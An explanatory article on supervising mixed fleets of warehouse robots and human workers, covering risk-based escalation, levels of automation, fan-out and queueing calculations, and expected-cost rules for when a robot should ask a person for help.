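# Supervising mixed fleets of robots and human workers with risk-based escalation

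## What a supervisor of robots and human workers does

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines that act by themselves, watches them or waits for them to call, and steps in when needed. Warehouses, factories and mines now run mobile robots this way, often alongside human staff. A mixed fleet consists of robots and workers who share a site and a flow of work under one supervisor or control room. No supervisor can attend to every move the robots make, so the robots carry out routine, low-risk actions alone and refer other cases to a person. Escalation means passing a decision from a robot to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. In risk-based escalation, the likelihood and severity of harm determine which decisions are passed on.

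*Mastering a robot workforce* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of one person supervising several robots. It concluded that even highly autonomous robots still require human oversight, and that this arrangement is efficient and flexible but strains the operator's attention.

In this invented example, which resembles real sites, a warehouse has 40 mobile robots, 25 human pickers, two floor technicians and one supervisor. The pickers take goods from shelves and load them onto carts, the robots carry the carts to the packing area, and the technicians clear spills and repair robots. The supervisor is responsible for all of this work and has a screen and a radio. Amazon describes its Proteus robot as lifting carts that weigh up to 800 pounds, planning its own path outside fenced areas and taking tasks from a management system that also directs human staff. Amazon also lists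 flow control specialists and robotic floor monitors among the jobs connected with its robots.

In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer whose work shaped this field, divided the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. In the warehouse, the supervisor would do the first two before the shift starts, by setting priorities and marking closed aisles on the map. Monitoring, diagnosing and intervening fill the day, and learning tends to get whatever time is left.

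### One blocked aisle

At 10:42 robot 17 turns into aisle 9 with a full cart. Its sensors detect something low and shiny across the floor, and the planning software stops the robot three metres short. Image recognition gives a probability of 0.7 that the object is packing film. The robot has room to pass on the left. It could also take a detour, but that would mean reversing a heavy cart into a junction that pickers use.

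If the software had put the probability of an empty carton at 0.99, the robot would have driven round it and logged it. At 0.7, the site's rules require the robot to send a request. The cut-off between these cases is the escalation threshold, which designers can calculate. Such a rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events occur. For example, about seven in ten of the objects scored at 0.7 as film should turn out to be film.

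The request contains a picture, a map position and a proposal to pass on the left at walking pace. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) describes a scheme of this kind and tests it on map-making and jigsaw puzzles. The supervisor in that scheme can approve, decline or edit a proposal. The designer must also decide in advance what the robot does when nobody answers: it might wait, ask again, move on to another task, or treat silence after a set time as approval or refusal. Treating silence as approval is tolerable when the robot is choosing between two empty routes, but it is a poor rule beside an unidentified object. Robot 17 therefore has a safe fallback, which is an action that endangers nobody if no answer comes. It stays where it is with its lights flashing, and after three minutes the traffic software sends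 other robots round the aisle.

The supervisor is on the radio about a late truck and opens the request after 50 seconds. The picture shows film in a puddle. The supervisor takes 40 seconds to decline the proposal, close aisle 9 on the map, order the robot to reverse out and send a technician. The system logs the picture, the probability, the times and the answer. Later the technician adds that a bottle of detergent had burst, and without this entry nobody could check whether the robot was right to send the request.

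A wrong "proceed" would have done more damage than dirtying one wheel. Stinson (2019), in *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers*, an MIT thesis on Amazon's robot floors, found that a spill can go unnoticed for some time while passing robots spread it, until several of them break down. The time a robot waits for an answer also matters. Sidaoui and colleagues assume that a supervisor is ready and able to help whenever a robot requests it, which is the assumption most likely to fail with 40 robots on the floor.

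### Three layers of protection

As robot 17 backs out, a picker steps behind the cart and the robot stops at once. This is a protective stop, an automatic halt by safety-rated equipment that needs no decision from the supervisor. The international standard for driverless trucks, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), describes two devices that can trigger one: a bumper that reacts to touch, and a "virtual bumper" that senses people or objects within a detection zone without contact. The virtual bumper's signal may also change the truck's speed or path. ISO also defines automatic restart, in which the truck resumes on its own once the conditions that stopped it have cleared. The control room doesn't need to be told about a stop that clears this way. Proteus works similarly. According to Fortune (2022), it projects a green beam as it travels, waits when a person steps into the beam's range, and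 continues once the person has moved.

The second layer is the robot's own planning, which covers its speed and route and when to wait, go round or send a request. The third is the supervisor's judgement, which suits questions that can wait seconds or minutes, such as whether to close an aisle or which job a technician should leave unfinished.

The third layer cannot prevent collisions because a robot travels too far before a person can react. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers three metres in the two seconds a person takes to react, even if that person is already looking at the right picture. At that speed, robot 17 would have covered 75 metres in the 50 seconds it waited. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan cites his 1967 work with William Ferrell on tasks where avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object required faster reactions than a distant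 operator could provide, even with no delay on the communication link.

The first two layers also have gaps. Sidaoui and colleagues give the example of a laser scanner that fails to detect a transparent obstacle. The robot detects no error and sends no request, so the supervisor learns of the problem only by looking or from someone on the floor.

### From undersea robots to levels of automation

The idea of reporting only exceptions to managers predates robots. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces it to nineteenth-century writing on factory management and to Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive condensed reports on which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results. Computers later took over this marking.

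Supervisory control of machines grew out of remote handling. After 1945, engineers built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material, then versions for the deep sea and for space. By 1965, experiments had shown that people steer remote machines badly when there is a time delay, and the lunar lander Surveyor soon demonstrated the problem on a real mission. A machine that could complete short stretches of work alone avoided this problem. Sheridan compared the arrangement to a human supervisor directing a subordinate, and noted that one station could supervise many machines and that the machines need not be far away.

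This work produced a ten-level scale that later writers usually credit to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The table follows the version that Dekker and Woods reprint, applied to aisle 9.

| Level | What the machine does | In aisle 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The supervisor steers the robot out |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows all possible routes |
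| 3 | Narrows the list | The screen shows three routes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one route |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot waits for a yes |
| 6 | Acts unless vetoed in time | The robot reverses in 20 seconds unless stopped |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The robot reverses and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, reports if asked | The supervisor must look it up |
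| 9 | Acts, reports if it so decides | A message may or may not come |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | No message, no veto |

Level 1 amounts to remote driving, in which a person directly controls a machine's movement from a distance. Robot 17 received remote assistance, meaning that the supervisor supplied information and a decision while the robot kept control of its movement.

A single scale cannot show that a machine may do one part of a job alone and leave another to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Robot 17 photographed and classified the object by itself but left the supervisor to choose the action.

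*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) recommends that when one person supervises several uncrewed vehicles, the first two stages should be heavily automated but risky choices only moderately, unless the software is perfectly reliable. This recommendation is based partly on a simulated battlefield task in which an aid gave either plain information or recommendations. When the aid was wrong, decisions became much less accurate with recommendations but not with plain information. The harm was greater when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, presumably because people relied more on the better aid. If that carries over to warehouses, the supervisor should see the picture of the puddle before seeing the proposal to drive past it.

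### Watching, objecting and approving

Under continuous monitoring, the supervisor watches all 40 robots and spots problems without being alerted. This can catch errors that the robots fail to detect, but it depends on one person staying attentive all day. Under management by consent, level 5 in the table, a robot waits for approval before it acts. If this applied to every turn and detour, most of the fleet would be stuck waiting for the supervisor.

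Management by exception takes two forms. The robot either acts unless a person objects, as at level 6, or works alone and asks only about cases outside its permitted range. Risk-based escalation combines the second form with consent. Robot 17 worked without needing permission until it encountered the film, which it could not pass without approval.

Dekker and Woods doubted that a machine could pick out the exceptions. They distinguish an anomaly, where the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is dealing with the anomaly is not coping or soon will not be. A robot that finds its way round a blocked aisle has met an anomaly but not an exception. If it has tried two detours and is now blocking a fire door, there is an exception. A sensor threshold can detect a blocked aisle far more easily than it can detect that the robot is not coping.

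Researchers gave working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes, then had them handle invented incidents together. Early intervention was hard for the controllers to justify and added to their workload, while late intervention meant taking over a situation that was already deteriorating. Automatic flags did not resolve this dilemma, because designers typically set the trigger too early or too late. The dilemma is milder on a warehouse floor because robots, unlike aircraft, can stop and wait, but it remains since a stopped robot blocks others.

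### What can go wrong with the supervisor's attention

A false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong. For example, a robot reports a person lying in aisle 4, and the supervisor finds a coat. A miss is a problem that triggers no alert, as when a robot drives through clear liquid without slowing. False alarms leave a record, but a miss often goes unnoticed until somebody finds evidence of it, such as wheel tracks from the spill.

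Novelty is how much a situation differs from those the robot was trained or tested on. The first delivery of mirrored gift boxes is novel to a robot that has encountered only brown cardboard. Novelty is separate from danger, so the boxes may be harmless, while a forklift coming fast round a corner is familiar but dangerous.

Workload is the demand these tasks place on the supervisor. One rough measure is utilisation, the share of working time the supervisor spends on requests. If each of the 40 robots sends one request an hour and each request takes 40 seconds, the robots occupy the supervisor for about 27 minutes of the hour, a utilisation of 44 per cent before counting any radio calls. The same reasoning underlies fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can handle.

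Low utilisation can also make a supervisor miss problems, because people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. This is called the vigilance decrement. After two quiet hours, the supervisor may look straight at the dot marking a robot stalled in front of an emergency exit and fail to register it. Alarm fatigue arises in the opposite condition, when many alarms that needed no action make people respond to later ones more slowly, more weakly or not at all. If a badly placed mirror has set off thirty "blocked aisle" alerts since breakfast, the supervisor may well approve the thirty-first without opening the picture, which could show a real hazard such as a puddle.

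Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In aisle 9, the supervisor needs to know that the robot has halted, that a spill halted it, and that four pickers' next orders will take them there at eleven. Walking over to look may not help much, because on the floors Stinson studied, staff standing at the edge could see only a few feet in. The supervisor therefore relies largely on the screen.

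### How the people in the fleet differ from the robots

A supervisor's map may show both pickers and robots as moving dots, but pickers can get hurt. A supervisor can send a robot to the edge of a spill to take a better photograph, but must have the area cleared before sending a person. Stinson reports that on Amazon's fenced robot floors, staff must take large areas out of service before they can enter safely, so each repair blocks routes and forces other robots to take longer ones. In the United States, ANSI describes the R15.08 safety standards as having separate parts for the robot's maker, its integrator and its user, and as intended mainly for workplaces where the people around the robots have been trained.

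People can also refuse an order, whereas a robot can reject one only if its software provides for it. A technician who sees a robot still moving in a supposedly closed aisle can stay out, and the supervisor should treat that refusal as information about the aisle.

Workers notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. A picker might smell an overheating battery or see a shelf starting to lean, and report it by radio. These reports arrive outside the queue of robot requests, and no software has ranked them by risk. Workers' observations can also lead to changes in the equipment. Amazon made its mobile shelving yellow after workers asked for a colour that would make it easier to see into the bins.

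A supervisor cannot do some work remotely, such as mopping up detergent or freeing film from an axle. With two technicians for 40 robots, a third simultaneous breakdown has to wait, however quickly the supervisor responds. Designers who count only the supervisor's time will therefore overestimate what the site can handle.

### The kinds of evidence

Calculations can show how many requests one person could answer in an hour and when a request is worth making, but the results are only as good as the assumed times and probabilities. Robot tests measure how often a machine detects that it is in trouble, usually among obstacles that the researchers chose. In experiments on operators, researchers can isolate a cause by changing only the number of robots or the rate of false alarms, but a session of an hour or two reveals little about how operators perform after dozens of shifts.

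Much of the experimental work also comes from settings unlike a warehouse. An earlier review by Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, covered 35 studies, most of which dealt with search and rescue and only a small share with logistics. Twenty-two measured workload, 18 of them with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which operators rate the demands of the task themselves.

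Studies of deployed fleets observe staff who know the site, working under the real pace and boredom of the job. However, companies choose what to release, and Stinson's thesis disguises its data to protect Amazon's own data. Incident reports give the most detail on how an escalation failed, sometimes second by second. They cannot give a failure rate, because nobody reports the requests that a supervisor answered correctly and in time.

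## Calculating how many robots one person can supervise

The simplest estimate of a supervisor's capacity uses two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with one robot's request. Suppose each robot in the warehouse works for 40 minutes on average between requests, and the supervisor spends 40 seconds on each request. While one robot works alone for 2,400 seconds, the supervisor can help 60 others for 40 seconds each. Counting the first robot as well gives 61, which is the fan-out:

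$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}} = \frac{2400 + 40}{40} = 61$$

Researchers devised this formula for ground robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treat it as an ideal upper bound. To reach it, the supervisor would have to work without pausing, and each robot's request would have to arrive exactly when the supervisor finished the previous request.

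Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to 121. A designer can double the neglect time by having the robots send half as many requests. The formula gives 121 whether or not the missing requests mattered, so a high fan-out isn't evidence that a fleet is safe.

### Adding the time robots spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell added three kinds of waiting. An interaction wait lasts while the operator works out what is wrong, decides what to do and sends the instruction. It includes reorientation, the time the operator takes to switch from the last robot's problem and understand the new one. A queue wait occurs when the operator is busy with another robot. A wait from lost situation awareness occurs when the operator hasn't noticed that a robot needs attention.

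The interaction wait is already part of the interaction time, so only the other two change the formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{queue wait} + \text{unnoticed wait}} + 1$$

If each warehouse request waited 60 seconds before the supervisor turned to it, the estimate would fall from 61 robots to 25.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Each person used one of four kinds of decision support. The simplest was a text table of the schedule. The most automated was a form of management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Interaction waits averaged 82 seconds, queue waits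 35 seconds and waits from lost situation awareness 264 seconds.

The researchers then put the times from the busier session into both formulas. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. The drop was 36 per cent under management by exception, so automating the routine actions had not removed the problem. One kind of support highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones already in need of help.

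These percentages are drops in a calculated limit. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could manage more, and only three people used each kind of support. The experiment could not time reorientation separately, because mouse clicks showed when an operator turned to a drone but not when the operator understood its problem. The software recorded lost situation awareness when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, so it could presumably have counted time the operator spent thinking about that drone. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a warehouse. The unnoticed wait was still long enough to be a good reason to have robots send requests, although this helps only with problems that the robots detect.

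The revised formula also treats all waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time. When robot 17 waits because the supervisor is helping robot 4, those seconds already count as robot 4's interaction time. Counting them twice lowers the estimate of how many robots one person can supervise. The formula cannot predict how long robots will wait in a larger fleet, which requires a model of the queue.

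### The warehouse as a queue

Engineers have long used such a model for factory repairs. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) describes it as an assembly line with a fixed number of machines and one repairman, who fixes them in the order they break down. In the warehouse, the supervisor corresponds to the repairman and a request to a breakdown.

Let N be the number of robots and r the interaction time divided by the neglect time, here 1/60. When n robots need help, the supervisor is dealing with one of them and the rest are waiting. The other N − n are still working, and any of them may send the next request. Over a long period, the number needing help rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back from n + 1 to n. The probability of n + 1 robots needing help is therefore (N − n)r times the probability of n. Applying this step repeatedly, and making the probabilities add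 up to one, gives the share of time in which no robot needs help:

$$p_0 = \frac{1}{\sum_{n=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-n)!}\, r^n}$$

The supervisor's utilisation is 1 − p₀. Dividing it by the interaction time gives X, the number of requests the supervisor completes per second. Each robot goes through a cycle of working, waiting and receiving help, which takes N/X seconds on average. Hence:

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{N}{X} - \text{neglect time} - \text{interaction time}$$

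| Robots | Supervisor busy | Mean wait | Robots waiting or being helped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64% | 61 seconds | 1.6 |
| 50 | 78% | 111 seconds | 3.0 |
| 61 | 91% | 231 seconds | 6.2 |

Going from 40 robots to 61, the fan-out limit, enlarges the fleet by about half but nearly quadruples the average wait, to almost four minutes. The supervisor is still idle 9 per cent of the time, because random timing produces both idle spells and backlogs. In aisle 9, the traffic software diverted other robots after three minutes, so such diversions would become routine with 61 robots.

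Small changes in interaction time have large effects on workload and waiting time. If reorientation added ten seconds to every request, a supervisor with 40 robots would be busy 78 per cent of the time and the mean wait would rise from 61 seconds to 129.

In the model, requests arrive at random and independently of one another. A robot that has just received help is as likely to need it again in the next minute as one that has worked alone for an hour. Interaction times also vary at random around their average. The supervisor answers requests one at a time, in order of arrival, and has no other work, such as answering the radio.

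In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler modeled a similar queue for one remote pilot managing several air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. They counted only the pilot's radio calls to air traffic control. The call lengths came from an earlier experiment with pilots, in which 1,075 calls averaged about 14 seconds. The researchers simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size.

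| Aircraft | Pilot busy with calls | Mean wait for a call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Earlier studies found that operators perform worse when they are busy less than 40 per cent or more than 70 per cent of the time. In the simulation, a pilot with six to ten aircraft stayed between those limits. The simulation let the pilot switch between calls instantly, which Saephan and Sadler acknowledge is unrealistic. A real pilot would also have duties besides the radio, so ten is probably too high.

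### When many robots ask at once

The assumption most likely to fail in a warehouse is that requests arrive independently. Suppose a wireless fault stops 20 of the 40 robots at once, and each needs the supervisor to confirm that it can continue. At 40 seconds per request, the last robot waits 19 × 40 = 760 seconds, or 12 minutes 40 seconds, while the supervisor deals with the other 19. The average wait is over six minutes even if no other request arrives. Hourly utilisation doesn't show these delays, because the 20 requests take 13 minutes 20 seconds of work whether they arrive together or spread over the hour. A blackout in San Francisco caused a burst of this kind among driverless taxis.

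In NASA's simulations, calls sometimes bunched together between long quiet spells, even without a common cause. As a result, for a given number of aircraft, the runs in which the pilot was least busy overall often had longer queues than typical runs.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a remote support centre for driverless cars. When a car approaches a situation it may not be able to handle, software simulates many ways the situation could develop and sends them all to remote workers at once, as a batch. In the model, doubling the number of tasks in each batch doubled the staff needed, while doubling the number of requests per hour required less than twice the staff. A manager who treats batches as a faster stream of single tasks will therefore hire too few people.

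A rough calculation based on their approximation shows why. Suppose the work would keep 30 people busy on average if no task had to wait. If tasks arrive singly, the number in progress has a variance of 30. If they arrive in batches of n, the average stays the same but the variance is multiplied by (n + 1)/2, so batches of five triple it. To keep the chance of running out of staff near 1 per cent, a manager adds about 2.33 standard deviations to the average, which gives about 43 people for single tasks and 52 for batches of five.

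Even when an operator's average workload is low, several robots may need help at once. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, trained single robot arms on tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod. A person stepped in when an arm failed to reset the objects for its next attempt. They multiplied the share of time spent on these interventions by ten to estimate that ten robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. They warned that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. The highest figure came from 42 seconds of help during a run of about 23 minutes, so one difficult recovery could have changed it considerably. Qiao and colleagues suggested staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that needs help, but did not test this with several robots.

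### Sharing requests between supervisors

Pooling means several supervisors answer requests from one shared queue. If two supervisors each look after their own 40 robots, the mean wait is 61 seconds. If they share all 80, the mean wait falls to 26 seconds because a request waits only when both are busy. Each supervisor is still busy about 65 per cent of the time. Twenty simultaneous requests also clear faster, with the last waiting six minutes. But if the wireless fault stops 20 robots in each half of the site, the last robot again waits 12 minutes 40 seconds.

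The gain from pooling also depends on both supervisors knowing the whole floor. If unfamiliarity adds ten seconds to every request, the pooled wait becomes 68 seconds, slightly longer than with separate fleets.

Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. When requests arrive one at a time and independently, the spare staff needed grows roughly with the square root of the workload. Under the same 1 per cent rule, work that keeps 25 people busy on average needs about 37 people, or 12 spare, while work that keeps 100 people busy needs about 123, or 23 spare. A warehouse with one supervisor gets none of this benefit and must keep some of that person's time free.

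*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends that robots repairing computing equipment in orbit be busy no more than 60 to 70 per cent of the time until planners have simulated the queue in detail. Closer to full use, a burst of faults or a failed first repair can cause very long delays. The paper also gives Erlang C, the standard formula for the chance that every robot in a team is busy, but recommends it only for a first check because real faults come in bursts and some repairs take far longer than average. If the 60 to 70 per cent limit is applied to a supervisor, one person could take on the 40 robots in the warehouse but not 50.

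### Remote supervisors for road vehicles

Calculations for self-driving cars show much larger savings. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, estimated how many remote supervisors would be needed for highway merges in three California counties. They used road-sensor counts to reconstruct the traffic at 1,097 merge points on one Wednesday in 2018, then assumed that a quarter, half or three-quarters of the vehicles were self-driving. A supervisor watched a merging car only if that car and a vehicle on the highway could both reach the merge point within five seconds.

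In every scenario, the peak number of supervisors was less than 1 per cent of the number needed for one per vehicle. In Los Angeles County, with half the vehicles driving themselves and making room for each other, the peak was 36 supervisors instead of 10,181.

Most of that reduction comes from counting only merges. Supervising every merge in that scenario, even onto an empty highway, would have taken 60 people. The fall from 10,181 to 60 depends on the assumption that the cars can handle everything else on the highway alone, including lane changes and roadworks. The five-second rule reduces the number further, from 60 to 36. Hickert and colleagues also calculated the peak in hindsight, from a single day, and allowed no breaks or time between tasks. Their result supports calling on supervisors for particular events instead of assigning one to each car, but it cannot be used as a staffing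 ratio for a whole journey.

The same study estimated the benefit of pooling the three counties' supervisors when a quarter of the vehicles were self-driving. If 90 per cent of the merges that needed a supervisor had to get one immediately, the pooled team could be 25 per cent smaller than the three separate teams combined. If the requirement rose to 99.9999 per cent, the team could be 37 per cent smaller. Pooling reduces staffing more when the safety requirement is stricter, provided the counties' busy moments don't coincide.

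Remote driving requires a different calculation because each driver is occupied for a whole trip. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, asked whether a ride-hailing company could employ fewer remote drivers than it has vehicles. In their model, a driver steers the nearest idle vehicle to the customer and then to the destination. Employing fewer drivers leaves more vehicles idle, so the nearest one is likely to be closer and the pick-up shorter. But the company also has fewer drivers to serve customers, and which effect is larger depends on how many vehicles it has relative to demand.

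Yang (2023), in *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services*, sets out three regimes for customers who leave if no driver is free:

- When vehicles are scarce, cutting the number of drivers can increase the number of customers served, sometimes by a significant amount.
- In an intermediate regime, a cut can still help, but in large systems the gain is negligible.
- When vehicles are plentiful, a cut always loses some customers, but a very large system could shed at least half its drivers with little loss.

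Yang suggests that the model could also apply to remotely driven forklifts. The model is less relevant to robot 17, which steers itself and needs only a decision, but it shows that the time a person spends on each job can depend on the size of the team.

### What the models leave out

These calculations don't measure whether the supervisor's answers are right. Approving robot 17's proposal without opening the picture would have shortened the interaction time, reduced the queue and raised the fan-out, but it would also have sent the robot through detergent. The models also assume that fatigue and pressure don't affect interaction time. In the NASA data, calls were slightly shorter when pilots had 12 aircraft instead of four, and experiments on operators have measured the effect on accuracy.

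Using an average interaction time can also mean overlooking the occasional long job. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of interfaces for controlling automated vehicles at roadworks, repeats an unanswered question from earlier research about how many extra operators a control room needs when one vehicle requires a takeover. If the warehouse supervisor spent ten minutes driving one robot remotely, about nine of the other 39 would be waiting by the end.

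Another simplification is that the supervisor answers requests in order of arrival. A robot blocking a fire exit would wait behind five robots that had found packing film. Answering the most dangerous request first would shorten that robot's wait and lengthen the others', leaving the average about the same. The average wait therefore doesn't show whether urgent requests were answered in time.

The calculation also leaves out the human workers. The pickers' radio calls add to the supervisor's work, and a robot may wait half an hour for a technician even when the supervisor answers it within a minute.

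Most of the models also fix the rate of requests in advance, but a robot may be able to choose whether to ask for help. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that learn when to join the operator's queue and when to carry on alone. An earlier model of such choices ignored the consequences of a robot trying to solve a problem alone and failing. A robot in the warehouse with ten requests ahead of it would wait nearly seven minutes. Trying a detour would make sense if the robot would lose only a little time by failing, but not if failure meant reversing a heavy cart into a junction full of pickers.

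## Calculating when a robot should ask for help

Asking for help takes the supervisor's time and delays the robot, while carrying on alone may cause harm. The expected-cost rule multiplies the severity of a harm by its probability and compares the result with the burden of asking.

Let p be the probability that the robot causes harm if it acts alone, and C the cost of that harm. On average, acting alone costs pC. Asking costs h for the supervisor's time and d for the delay. Some danger also remains, because there is a probability m that the supervisor misses the problem and lets the robot go ahead. The average cost of asking is therefore h + d + mpC, and the robot should ask when this is less than pC. Rearranging gives:

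$$p > \frac{h + d}{(1 - m)\,C}$$

Suppose each request for help costs $2 in time and delay, and the supervisor misses one problem in ten. If clearing a jammed tote (a plastic box for goods) from a conveyor costs $20, the robot should ask for help when the chance of a jam is above 2 / (0.9 × 20), or 11 per cent. For a possible injury, with an illustrative cost of $200,000, the threshold is 2 / (0.9 × 200,000), or 1 in 90,000.

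*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. A simulated person answers the question and names the true cause 80 per cent of the time. With these numbers, the arm should ask if its own diagnosis is less than 59 per cent likely to be right. If a question costs 6 units, the cut-off drops to 24 per cent, and at 10 units asking is never worthwhile.

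They also assign a penalty of 0.5 units to a third choice, consulting another of the robot's own sensors. When the arm dropped an object, a classifier using force readings identified the cause 99 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the best classifier using images. A warehouse robot could similarly photograph an object from a second angle before interrupting anyone.

The value of m should also allow for correct answers that the robot misinterprets. Pathak and Krishna gave four AI models the same answers in two forms, one using the wording of the listed causes and one using everyday phrases. Two of the models picked the right cause nearly 80 per cent of the time with the listed wording, but only about half the time with everyday phrases. Buttons marked "proceed", "reverse" and "wait" would avoid most of these misinterpretations.

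Because m differs from case to case, a robot can make fewer requests by predicting when help will work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to ask when it was unlikely to make progress alone and earlier interventions in similar situations had helped. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors. It made about 11 requests per ten-minute session, compared with 17 under fixed rules that reacted to slow progress. It also explored more ground, and participants reported a lower workload. Failure in that task mostly meant lost time, but where somebody could get hurt, a low chance that help will work is a reason for the robot to stop.

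The rule leaves out stopping or taking another route, which is often the best choice. Suppose a detour costs $5 and driving straight on has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone. On average, driving on costs $2,000 and asking costs $202, because the supervisor still misses one danger in ten. The robot should take the detour without asking.

### Why safety-critical actions need fixed classes

The injury threshold requires far more precision than robots' probability estimates have. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that predicts whether a robot arm will complete its task. In 151 physical trials, the predicted and actual success rates differed by about 0.10 on average. That error is nearly as large as the tote threshold and 9,000 times the injury threshold. Injury risks of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100,000 fall on opposite sides of the injury threshold, but no robot can reliably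 tell them apart.

Pathak and Krishna recommend ignoring a model's stated confidence and measuring how often the model is right about each type of failure. One of their models gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another gave 100. These were small open models, so stronger ones may do better. Measuring works for totes but takes too long for injuries. If an action causes no harm in n trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of harm is no higher than 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, calls the rule of three. About 27 harmless trials would therefore support a rate below the tote threshold, but meeting the injury threshold would take 270,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) raises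 this to about 414,000. Even then, the trials would establish only an average rate, not whether the robot could pick out the dangerous cases.

Common actions need a much lower risk than 1 in 90,000. If each of the 40 robots passes a picker ten times an hour, the fleet makes 1.6 million passes in a year of 4,000 working hours. At a risk of 1 in 90,000 per pass, about 18 people would be injured every year. Limiting injuries to one a century would require a rate of about one per 16 million robot-hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish software failure rates below one per 10 million hours. Their example has a stricter target of about one failure per 10 billion hours, and testing for it would take 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

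Designers should therefore sort safety-critical actions into classes and fix the response to each class in advance. Entering a closed aisle, for instance, would always require approval, whatever probability the software reports. The classes have to be narrow, because if every pass near a picker required approval, the supervisor would receive 400 requests an hour, which would take more than four hours to handle. Routine passes have to rely on speed limits and the protective stop, so that the supervisor can review the rarer actions that these cannot make safe.

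Fixed classes also reduce the need to put a price on each injury. The $200,000 figure is arbitrary, and if the harm were a death priced at $10 million, the threshold would be 1 in 4.5 million. The formula also combines costs to different people, since the company saves the supervisor's time while the picker suffers the injury. Whoever draws up the classes still has to weigh costs, but can do so openly and with the workers present.

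### When the supervisor is busy

When other robots are waiting, each new request delays them too. If this raises h + d from $2 to $6, both thresholds triple. The robot then asks for help only when the probability of a jam is above 33 per cent or the probability of an injury is above 1 in 30,000.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proves that a moving threshold is the optimal way for an AI model to decide when to pass questions to a queue of human experts. The proof assumes that every error is equally serious and that the experts are always right. When the queue is full, the model's own answer goes out unchecked. In a warehouse, the same policy would make robots stop asking about possible injuries when the supervisor was most overloaded.

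It makes sense to let the tote threshold rise with the queue, because the worst outcome is a few more jams. But if the injury threshold also rises, a robot is allowed to impose three times as much risk on a picker without asking, to save $4. A longer queue doesn't make the picker any safer, and the robot can usually wait in its safe fallback.

Safety thresholds can stay fixed, even though stopped robots can block an exit or force pickers into a forklift lane, and a long queue can hide an urgent request. The supervisor can deal with these problems by answering the most dangerous requests first, suspending tote requests or calling in a colleague. If safety requests alone are too many for one person, the site should run fewer robots.

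The rule works even worse if the supervisor makes more mistakes when busy. If m rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while a request costs $6, the tote threshold rises to 50 per cent and the injury threshold to 1 in 20,000. The robot would ask for help less often because the help is less reliable, even though acting alone is no safer than before.

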